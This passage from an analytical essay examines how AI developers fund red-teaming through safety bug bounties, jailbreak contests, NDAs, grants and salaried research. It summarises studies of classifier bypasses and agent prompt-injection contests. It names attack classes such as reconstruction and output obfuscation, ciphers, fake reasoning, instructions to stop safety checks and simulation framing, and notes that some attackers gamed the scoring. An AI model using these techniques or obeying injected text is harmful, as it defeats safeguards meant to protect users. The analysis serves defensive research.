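Prompt injection gets better treatment, probably because it harms someone in a way that a reviewer can see. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) offers rewards when text planted by an attacker hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post that compares the three companies' rules, Google excludes prompt injection as such but pays when an injection makes one of its products take a harmful action or reveal private information. Both companies require the hunter to show what the injection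 did, but not why it worked.

OpenAI also requires that the hijacking work at least half the time. The post argues that this is far too demanding because an attack that rarely works can still do serious harm. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries. However, OpenAI's detailed rules allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can prove that the result was "not a one-off fluke".

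Reviewers need to reproduce what they pay for, but a high threshold excludes much of the evidence useful for studying mechanisms. For example, the two attacks that Wei and colleagues used to test competing objectives on GPT-4 worked on no more than a quarter of requests, even at full strength. That figure is a share of requests rather than repeated runs, so it isn't strictly comparable with OpenAI's rule, but a reviewer who looked only at attacks that usually work would have missed the result.

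The safety programme is also small. Its top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn of the news site DIGIT, while the maximum for a security flaw was $100,000. By the time of the 2026 post, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was reluctant to pay. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

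In November 2026 OpenAI sharply raised its bounties for software security flaws, but not for model behaviour. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also announced a plan to have an outside security firm help attack its systems. The increase may slightly reduce the attention model failures receive because, by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, hunters who can look for either kind of flaw will shift towards the kind that now pays more.

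### Smaller vendors

The three big developers are more explicit than most of the industry. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for vulnerability reporting policies at 264 companies with substantial AI products, using a list from the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

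The policies that do mention AI treat its flaws very differently:

| Flaw | Share of policies that accept it |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 17% |

These shares presumably count only the policies that explicitly include or exclude the flaw, so they are based on small numbers, but their order is still informative. Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that threaten their property or their customers' data, and mostly refuse reports of users getting the model to produce something it shouldn't. Prompt injection and jailbreaks are both unsolved, so how hard they are to fix can't fully explain why companies treat them differently.

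Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" ones, typically companies that build models, say which AI flaws they want to hear about. Another 115 accept reports but don't mention AI, and 103 either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. They also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors. Most incidents concerned harmful content, whereas vendors and academics focused on technical attacks. Written policies are an imperfect guide to what companies do, and a company that doesn't mention jailbreaks might still thank someone for reporting one.

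### What the private programmes buy

Only the private programmes pay for jailbreaks, and they set tests that anybody can mark as passed or failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five dangerous biology questions, starting from a fresh conversation and without setting off the company's moderation system. OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward in July 2026 (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Anthropic's rewards have risen too, from up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in August 2024 to up to $25,000 for one that defeated an unreleased version of its safeguard classifiers (Anthropic, 2025). The 2026 comparison lists its current maximum as $35,000.

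In an earlier round, OpenAI (2025) set ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all of them, but $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. The extra $15,000 rewards an attack that applies broadly. Finding one is a step towards understanding a mechanism, because a prompt that defeats ten refusals is more likely to exploit something basic about the model than one that defeats a single refusal. But the winner could have found it just by trying thousands of variations.

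Paying only for the first success has another drawback. Two universal jailbreaks that work for different reasons are more useful to a researcher than either alone, because comparing them might reveal which features matter. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, the second finder could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion.

### Extra money for a better report

None of the six programmes pays for an explanation without a working attack, though some pay more when a report explains the attack well. Google pays up to $30,000 for an AI flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. VPNHub quotes Google as saying that the base reward stops at $20,000 and that bonuses for quality and novelty can raise it by half. A novelty bonus is close to what Manso's theory supports, because it makes unfamiliar kinds of flaw more profitable than familiar ones.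 Google pays it only for flaws that its programme accepts, which excludes jailbreaks.

OpenAI's new security bounties also include a multiplier for high-quality reports. The company values a reliable demonstration because it isolates the bug and shows when an attacker could exploit it, which for ordinary software is most of an explanation. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety programme pays the full $7,500 only for a severe, reproducible flaw reported with clear recommended fixes. That gives hunters some reason to work out the cause, though it's hard to see what anyone could recommend for a failure with no known defence.

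Anthropic's public rules can discourage bounty hunters from proving that several vulnerabilities share an underlying cause, because the company pays only one bounty for all of them. A hunter who proved that a single flaw was behind five exploits could turn five payments into one. The rule rightly aims to stop people from collecting repeatedly for variations on the same discovery, and it should push hunters towards new causes. It would do so more effectively if the person who identified the common cause earned a bonus. A report that only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation earns $100.

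Under the same rules, exploits may stop earning bounties once the developer thinks it understands their cause and starts work on it. Anthropic was redesigning how its coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before running commands, and warned hunters that it would probably close new reports of ways to bypass this step as duplicates.

### Secrecy

Anthropic's public programme lets researchers publish only after the company confirms in writing that they may. The company also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The private programmes, which pay for jailbreaks, are much stricter and don't permit publication without the company's consent. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's current jailbreak bounty also requires an NDA. Neither company pays for jailbreaks through the programmes that permit publication.

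There are good reasons for this secrecy. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone do great harm, and the developer needs time to block it. If the jailbreak belongs to an unsolved class of failures, an attacker who learns the mechanism can also build new exploits after the developer blocks the old one. That might justify keeping some explanations secret for longer than the prompts.

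But secrecy protects people only until attackers find the same thing themselves. Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline for serious software bugs to 30 days in 2027 because AI has made it more likely that someone else will rediscover a flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). The same argument probably applies to some jailbreaks, since UK AISI's testers found universal ones for GPT-5.6 within hours. A developer could also share the general failure and withhold the prompts, as Maple and colleagues recommend for their benchmark, but an NDA that covers "findings" doesn't distinguish between the two.

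Some of the secrecy is commercial. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, buys reports of flaws in many companies' models. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and counts 790 hidden ones, so about nine in ten are private. Paying customers get "early access" to hidden reports, hundreds of days ahead, which implies that 0DIN will eventually publish at least some of them. The proportion that stays secret permanently may therefore be much lower. Publication doesn't guarantee much understanding. Ten of the public summaries each describe a trick in a sentence or two, and a few suggest a cause, but none mentions a test of it.

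These terms are most clearly a problem because a flaw in one company's model is often present in other companies' models too. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Researchers repeatedly asked them where to report a flaw that affected several developers. Usually the researchers had to fill in several forms, which each require between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Many researchers hadn't known that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

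Nine of the twelve systems allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The twelve don't include OpenAI's biology bounty, so we can infer little from these figures about disclosure of the most valuable jailbreaks.

Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form, called FLARE-AI, for reporting any kind of AI flaw. The reporter answers a few questions that classify the report, adds further details only where they are relevant, and gets a standard file to send to several developers and public registries at once. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design it. The form would avoid a lot of duplicated effort, and a large collection of reports in one format could help researchers notice that exploits against different models share a cause. Reporters would not be paid, though, and sharing is optional. Someone who has signed an NDA with one developer would presumably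 still need that developer's permission before telling the others.

### Grants, fellowships and salaries

Grant agreements and employment contracts are seldom public, so the comparison with bounties has to rest largely on general practice.

A grant can pay for work that no bounty would cover. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) describes a cybersecurity grant programme that reviewed over a thousand applications in two years and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3% of applications, on subjects including prompt injection. Applicants had to persuade OpenAI to fund their proposal, but they didn't need a working attack before they could be paid.

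When the money goes to a university, the researchers can normally publish. Universities usually refuse to give a sponsor a veto, though many accept a delay of one to three months while the sponsor checks a draft for confidential information. American universities have a legal reason to refuse a veto, because export-control law exempts fundamental research and a project can lose that exemption if its researchers accept restrictions on publishing.

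A fellowship's terms depend more on where the fellow works. A fellow who tests a company's unreleased safeguards will probably have to sign an agreement much like an employee's, even if an outside programme pays the stipend, while one who studies open-weight models has no developer's secrets to keep.

Employees formally have the least freedom to publish. In Britain and the United States, an employer generally owns what its staff write for their jobs, and contracts usually forbid them to reveal confidential information. Yet employers do let staff publish a good deal. Three competing developers let their staff contribute to the paper by Nasr and colleagues, and Anthropic let Zhu and colleagues publish theirs, which drew partly on the company's own bounty. Zhu's paper suggests how exploits can add to public knowledge while remaining secret. Bounty hunters supply the exploits, salaried researchers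 run controlled comparisons, and the company allows the general result to be published without the prompts. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company decides what to publish, and outsiders never learn which results it withheld.

### Machine-written reports

Open bounties have also been strained by AI-generated reports. A language model can write a plausible vulnerability report in moments, but someone at the company has to read it. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a statement by Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for others, that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of such reports. In May, GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, began requiring a working demonstration of each bug. By July it had split its bounty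 into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Other organisers also restrict submissions. The bounty platform Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn their first payment. Cantina, another platform, takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. The bounty programme for Node.js, a popular programming tool, stopped accepting reports from people with no track record.

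Anthropic now closes theoretical reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration with every submission. This is probably the easiest way to stop machine-written speculation, though it excludes people who have correctly explained a weakness but haven't built an attack. Reviewers who demand proof can also reject reports of real flaws. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no bounty because the reviewers wanted evidence that it could have produced only by carrying out an attack.

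Oyama and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask when such barriers benefit the company that runs the bounty. In the model, researchers race attackers to find serious bugs, and they take part only if their expected earnings justify the deposit or the hours spent on a demonstration. Higher barriers drive some researchers away but don't deter attackers, who never submit reports, so attackers find more of the serious bugs first. The company benefits by having fewer reports to read.

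With the model's standard settings, stricter rules shrink the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who stay work harder, but not by enough to make up for the loss. If reading reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9%, from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. At a moderate reading cost, the savings from reading fewer reports almost offset this rise, and at higher reading costs the stricter rules save money overall. They never help a company that keeps adjusting its bounty to suit the conditions, because it can discourage excess entrants by paying less.

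The units are arbitrary and, in the model, fixing a bug closes it to attackers, so it fits ordinary software better than jailbreaks. But its main lesson, that barriers aren't worthwhile when reports are easy to check, may still apply to jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak should be easier to check than most software bugs, since the organiser can run the prompt against a fixed set of questions. The 2026 comparison of developers' programmes suggests letting a language model do the first round of marking. Developers seem to find that checking takes more work than this. Anthropic said it made its 2025 jailbreak bounty invitation-only so that it could give participants timely feedback, and an expert may have to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous.

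Entry requirements are hardest on people with no track record. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty about their affiliation and experience, and Anthropic has sought experienced red-teamers or people who had already found jailbreaks. A company may lose little at first by favoring experience, since veterans found most of the additional high-value bugs when Google raised its rewards. But every veteran was once a newcomer, and someone who brings an unfamiliar approach from another field is unlikely to have a red-teaming record. The 2026 post proposes a trial environment, without sensitive information, where newcomers could show what they can do. Immunefi's limit seems gentler than the Node.js rule because a beginner who may send one report a day can still earn a way past the restriction, while one who may send none has to build a record elsewhere.

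## Crowds, experts and salaried researchers against the same defences

Anthropic has let bounty hunters, the general public and government experts attack successive versions of its safeguard classifiers, which mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains the classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's tests are the closest thing to a direct comparison between ways of paying for attacks, though the classifiers, the rules and the attackers all changed from one test to the next.

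### The 2024 bounty

For the earliest test, Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, and invited 405 people. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. Participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about such weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme it told them which answers had passed and then let them resubmit once.

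An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and only nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that entrants spent 4,720 hours on the challenge (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and Anthropic paid out $95,000. That averages about $20 an hour, which is low pay for skilled work, and many entrants presumably earned little or nothing.

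The most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the marking scheme rather than defeating the classifiers. Some entrants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others got the model to write such long answers that they earned marks through volume. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this, since people work on what the sponsor measures. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a bug that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The company needed to know about the bug, but it didn't help explain why jailbreaks work.

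The failure to find a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence for the defence than it seems. This prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have sold it. The result also depended on the choice of questions, since one or two hard ones could keep any report from counting as universal. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question but only four on the hardest. And because Anthropic paid for answers with half the detail, entrants had no financial reason to look for anything better.

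### The February 2025 challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version of its guarded model to the public for a week. It refused 0.38 percentage points more harmless requests than an unguarded model. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people tried it, and 339 of them got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four entrants got past all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

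So about one user in 3,500 finished. We would expect something like this on a hard problem, given Boudreau and colleagues' work on software contests. A few dozen people picked at random from that crowd would almost certainly have found nothing, although a sponsor wouldn't hire at random.

It is hard to tell how much the money mattered. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Everyone who finished did so after the announcement, but by then they had also had more practice. Anthropic eventually paid $55,000, including $25,000 to two finishers who had won neither prize.

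The public did better than the invited bounty hunters but had an easier job. Public entrants faced different classifiers and fewer questions, and they learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer had passed. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it would have tried to block attacks as they appeared.

### Two classes of attack and a redesign

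Anthropic usually responds to a new jailbreak by having a language model write many variations on it and training the classifier to block them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), this should take days to weeks, and it works well against attacks closely related to the original but less well against others. This method still patches exploits, though it covers more of them at a time.

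By January 2026 the company had found two weaknesses that it thought called for a different design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, sort the attacks that exploited them into two classes:

- **Reconstruction attacks** split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless, and the model puts the pieces back together.
- **Output obfuscation attacks** get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could recognise the harm without also reading the request.

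The old system used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, and Anthropic attributes part of the system's weakness to this separation. The researchers therefore replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. In testing, entrants found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as before.

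The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. Later versions reduced this by running a lightweight check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. The researchers designed the lightweight check using about 7,000 exchanges from people's earlier attempts to break the system. They found that a check on the model's internal activity and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the two worked better together.

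This research goes beyond listing exploits by identifying a cause shared by attacks that look quite different, and predicting that a particular change would make them harder. But the evidence for the cause is indirect, because Cunningham and colleagues report the overall fall in serious vulnerabilities but not how many reconstruction or obfuscation attacks still worked after the redesign. The explanation is also narrower than the 2023 account by Wei and colleagues, because it concerns the layout of one company's safeguards rather than how developers train models in general.

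### Who found the two classes

Cunningham and colleagues credit both classes to "additional testing" and don't say who did it. Other documents from Anthropic narrow it down.

Anthropic's researchers had anticipated obfuscation before the public challenge. Sharma and colleagues had trained the original input classifier to block messages that set up a code or would make the answer unintelligible without the request. Entrants in the 2024 bounty tried various encodings anyway, without complete success. In the public challenge, the most successful strategies included using ciphers and replacing harmful keywords with innocent ones, both of which count as obfuscation. The challenge produced working examples of a weakness Anthropic already knew about and showed that its remedy wasn't good enough.

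Government testers seem to have contributed more to reconstruction attacks than bounty entrants did. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with universal jailbreaks that broke harmful text into harmless-looking components within a wider context, which closely matches the definition of a reconstruction attack. Some entrants in the 2024 bounty tried a related idea, breaking harmful tasks into innocent parts, but Anthropic doesn't report that any of them turned it into a universal jailbreak.

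The same announcement says that government teams found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that exploit. The announcement doesn't name the new design, but the exchange classifier fits the description.

This credit may be too generous, since Anthropic was celebrating a partnership with the two governments it was crediting. Bounty hunters also found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old design, and some of these may have shown the same weaknesses first. Anthropic hasn't published which classes they belonged to or when they were reported. The explanation is easier to attribute, because the researchers who grouped the attacks and proposed a common cause were all on Anthropic's staff.

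### Four versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions, using a bounty with eight questions. They call a vulnerability "high-risk" if a single attack gets passing answers to at least six of the eight. An answer again passes if it has at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Attacks that passed on all eight |
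|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters from the oldest version to the newest, but the counts are very small. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence for the two-stage system is somewhat better because it received more queries. Entrants found five vulnerabilities in it, compared with the between ten and eleven expected at the oldest version's rate.

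The bounty also changed before the two-stage test. Anthropic raised the top reward, cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, replaced four of the questions and gave entrants sample questions with the marking criteria. It also removed the credit allowance that had limited entrants' queries. Entrants who don't have to ration queries may send more for each discovery, which would lower the rate even if the defence were no stronger.

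Two other changes made the bounty more useful for research. Anthropic began paying slightly more for more detailed answers, and it required entrants to document how they had developed their attacks. A record of failed attempts could help others work out why the final attack succeeded, although Cunningham and colleagues don't report using the records for that.

### Experts outside the bounty

No bounty entrant found an attack that passed on all eight questions against the two-stage system. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't name these experts, but they thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions, so the experts may have come from one of those organisations.

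In February 2026 UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks. Its staff had spent months developing the method, which worked against both Anthropic's classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The institute considers it a general method, not a single exploit that a developer could patch. It advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, because a classifier that judges one conversation at a time may not be enough.

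The method has kept working for at least a few months. When Zhu and colleagues tested this automated search in May 2026, it still got past Anthropic's classifier nearly every time. They tested only the classifier, so their result doesn't show how well the method would work against monitoring of whole accounts.

This is the clearest case in the record of staff research producing something that outlasts an individual exploit. There is also reason to expect it to work on new targets, because the institute identified a weakness in how such classifiers operate and then found it at two companies. Anthropic has published no comparable bounty results.

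### People and programs against twelve defences

Crowds did better in tests by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defences in October 2025. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, using programs that repeatedly revise an attack based on its result. They also ran a prompt-injection contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 entrants.

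The contest covered only some of the twelve. Four defences, including the two aimed mainly at jailbreaks, faced the programs alone. But there were 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence, that both the contest entrants and one of the automated methods attacked:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contest entrants together | 100% |
| Best entrant among those who tried all 29 | 75% |
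| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

Two other entrants tried all 29 scenarios, and both did worse than the program. The crowd's advantage therefore came largely from its size. Hundreds of people tried a typical scenario and only one had to succeed, whereas the program ran once on each. Nasr and colleagues expect the program to do considerably better with several independent runs.

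On the other hand, the entrants broke every scenario with less information. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Such knowledge can help a good deal. In another automated test, against a defence called MELON, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing the design and 95% of the time once the researchers supplied it.

Neither the crowd nor the programs seem to have discovered a new attack mechanism. Nasr and colleagues say they propose no fundamentally new attack and that existing ideas are enough if the attacker applies them carefully and adapts them to the defence. The same types of attack worked whether or not the model had been given extra instructions as a defence.

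The contest didn't require new mechanisms either. Entrants earned more points for shorter attacks, and the shortest attack on each challenge won $200. The organisers hoped this would encourage innovation, and it may have, but entrants could also earn points by trimming words from an attack that already worked.

The researchers studied what the programs had found and noticed a flaw common to some defences that train a model on examples of earlier attacks. These models could mistake an attacker's text for instructions from the system itself, which partly explains why these defences failed.

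The programs also exploited the scoring in much the same way as the bounty hunters had. One learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which did little to test the defence. Nasr and colleagues caught these cases by checking the attacks by hand. Automatic scores can mislead whether the attacker is a program or a person working for a prize, so somebody has to be paid to check the results.

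The paper's most original finding is that tests against a fixed set of attacks are a poor guide to how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts. This explains why so many published defences had looked strong, and should help researchers judge new ones. A contest supplied some of the evidence, but only people free to compare a dozen defences could have drawn the conclusion.

### How much of the difference is due to payment

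Anthropic's experience doesn't establish that salaried experts beat bounty hunters. The fairest comparison is on the two-stage system, which both bounty entrants and outside experts attacked, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say how long the experts worked, what access they had or how they were paid. The contest by Nasr and colleagues mainly compared people with software, and the people who wrote the software included company staff and academics.

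Active entrants in the 2024 bounty averaged about 26 hours each, and the 339 people in the public challenge averaged about 11. The one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and UK AISI's method took months. Perhaps bounty hunters would have found more if they had kept going.

But the time people spend depends partly on how they are paid. A salaried team can work for months on a method that may never succeed, while a bounty hunter who did the same would risk months of income for a reward of at most $35,000. Manso's model suggests that paying for each success discourages this sort of search, so the difference in time is some evidence for paying in advance.

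Anthropic gave the government teams unreleased safeguards, unprotected models, internal documents and live classifier scores, and was in daily contact with them at critical stages. Bounty entrants got a description of the system and, later, sample questions and marking criteria. Anthropic thinks public bounties produce many varied reports while expert teams find subtler flaws, but the expert teams had so much more access that its experience can't show whether the access or the team mattered. A developer could offer the same access to a few vetted bounty hunters.

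Access to the classifiers' scores can't explain the institute's automated method, which needed to know only whether the system had blocked an input.

UK AISI used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, almost as many as all the bounty entrants together sent to the oldest version in Anthropic's comparison. Its accounts were exempt from bans, and it says an ordinary account would probably have been banned for triggering the classifiers so often. A freelance researcher without that exemption might have had the same idea but been unable to test it.

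The institute recruits specialists in attacking machine-learning systems, while Anthropic's bounty deliberately admitted some newcomers. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the automated method. Probably few bounty entrants could have built it, whatever the prize, though the institute's specialists might have done so for a large enough one.

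Government researchers may also look more inventive because they can publish. The institute described its method in general terms and withheld some details, while Anthropic's NDA might keep a bounty hunter's equally general discovery secret. That doesn't seem to have happened here. Anthropic confirmed that the institute's attack would have met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it was the first fully automated attack of its kind that Anthropic knew to have succeeded against its classifiers, so any bounty hunter who had built something similar apparently hadn't reported it.

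To isolate the effect of payment, a developer would have to draw attackers from one pool, give them the same access to the same classifiers, and randomly assign them to a stipend or payment by result. Anthropic had 800 applicants for its 2024 bounty and turned about half away, so it could probably have found enough people for such a test. Judges who didn't know how each person was paid could then score the explanations as well as the exploits.

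## What open competitions have found

Since 2023, contestants have made well over two million attacks on AI models in public competitions. The records of these contests can help test whether collecting many exploits is enough to reveal how attacks work. Most of the contests paid for attacks that worked, but a few required more general findings, such as a kind of failure or a trend across models.

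### The indirect prompt injection contest

Gray Swan AI ran one of the best-documented contests, which lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. An indirect prompt injection is placed in material the agent reads rather than typed straight to the agent.

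In each of 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking someone's email, and the entrant wrote one piece of the material the agent would read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep the user from noticing. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's final reply.

Every model failed at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had proposed the contest and its models performed best, but Gray Swan hid the models' names from entrants. The rates are a poor guide to real-world risk because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and Gray Swan had asked developers to switch off separate safeguard classifiers.

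### Sorting the attempts into 27 strategies

Dziemian and colleagues used language models for most of the sorting. One model described each attempt as a mixture of up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. A program grouped similar descriptions into nearly a thousand clusters, and other models summarised the clusters and merged them into a short list. The researchers inspected that list by hand, settled on 27 strategies and labelled every attempt with about four of them.

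Planting text that imitates the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%. Telling the model to stop its safety checks succeeded 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time. All three strategies were already known. Dziemian and colleagues call the second and third classic social engineering. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had already listed fake reasoning among the common strategies in a spring 2025 contest.

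The exact ranking of the strategies matters little, because 24 of the 27 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, and the gap between the top two could easily be chance. A typical attempt had four strategy labels, so a success usually counted towards several strategies. The leading strategies also differed between agents that used software tools, agents that wrote code and agents that operated a computer screen.

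This kind of sorting could hide a discovery. Merging a thousand clusters into 27 keeps the common attacks but tends to absorb the rare ones, and a new attack mechanism would probably first appear among those. The labels, like the categories in NIST's catalogue, also describe only what the attacker did.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked much more often on weaker models. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the spring 2025 contest.

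Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while a simpler trick is enough for a weaker model. That may be right, but even if it isn't, we would expect attacks that break tough models to work on more models than attacks that break weak ones. Suppose attacks differed only in strength, and models only in how much strength it takes to break them. An attack that broke the toughest model would then break most of the others too, whatever made it strong, while an attack that broke a weak model might not work on any tougher one.

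The choice of scenarios may also exaggerate the effect. Entrants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and every model may have been easier to attack in those. Comparing attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenarios would help settle this.

Even so, the models probably share a weakness, because the same text often worked on models from different companies. The contest didn't identify that weakness.

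### Five groups of near-identical attacks

The researchers also searched for attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with hardly any change in wording, and found five groups of them. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation and the attacker's text as the simulation's controls. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person wrote them all. Three of the other groups also had one author each, and nine people contributed to the remaining group.

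Activity was similarly concentrated across the contest, with the 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounting for about 88% of both attempts and successes. But Gray Swan could hardly have identified those four authors in advance, so an open contest may have been the cheapest way to find them.

The search method probably overstates the role of individuals because it looked for similar wording, which people produce when they reuse their own templates. It would have missed any entrants who exploited the same weakness in different words, and several such entrants would be better evidence of a mechanism than 63 near-copies by one author.

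### How the contest does on the three tests

The contest doesn't meet the standard for explanation. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the widely transferable attacks exploit a shared feature of how developers train models to follow instructions, but they didn't remove the suspected cause to see whether the attacks stopped working.

It does a little better on prediction. When the researchers reran the stored attacks on two models that hadn't been in the contest, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 35% on a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. This was an easy test, because both are close relatives of models in the contest. The researchers also reused old attacks rather than using a theory to predict which new ones would succeed.

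The evidence on whether strategies survive is more encouraging. Fake reasoning was common in spring 2025 and still had the highest success rate in the later contest, against newer models, though individual prompts may have stopped working in the meantime. A series of contests can reveal which strategies keep working, and those are good places to look for a mechanism.

### Larger prizes and fewer able entrants

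The spring 2025 contest was much larger. Gray Swan ran it for UK AISI and several developers, and it covered both indirect attacks and attacks typed directly to the agent.

| | Spring 2025 | Reported March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
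| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

The sponsors paid about four times as much and got about seven times as many successful attacks, but the knowledge they gained was much the same. Besides fake reasoning, common strategies included disguising text as the system's own instructions and faking the start of a new session. Zou and colleagues also found templates that worked across many tasks. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three of Google's models.

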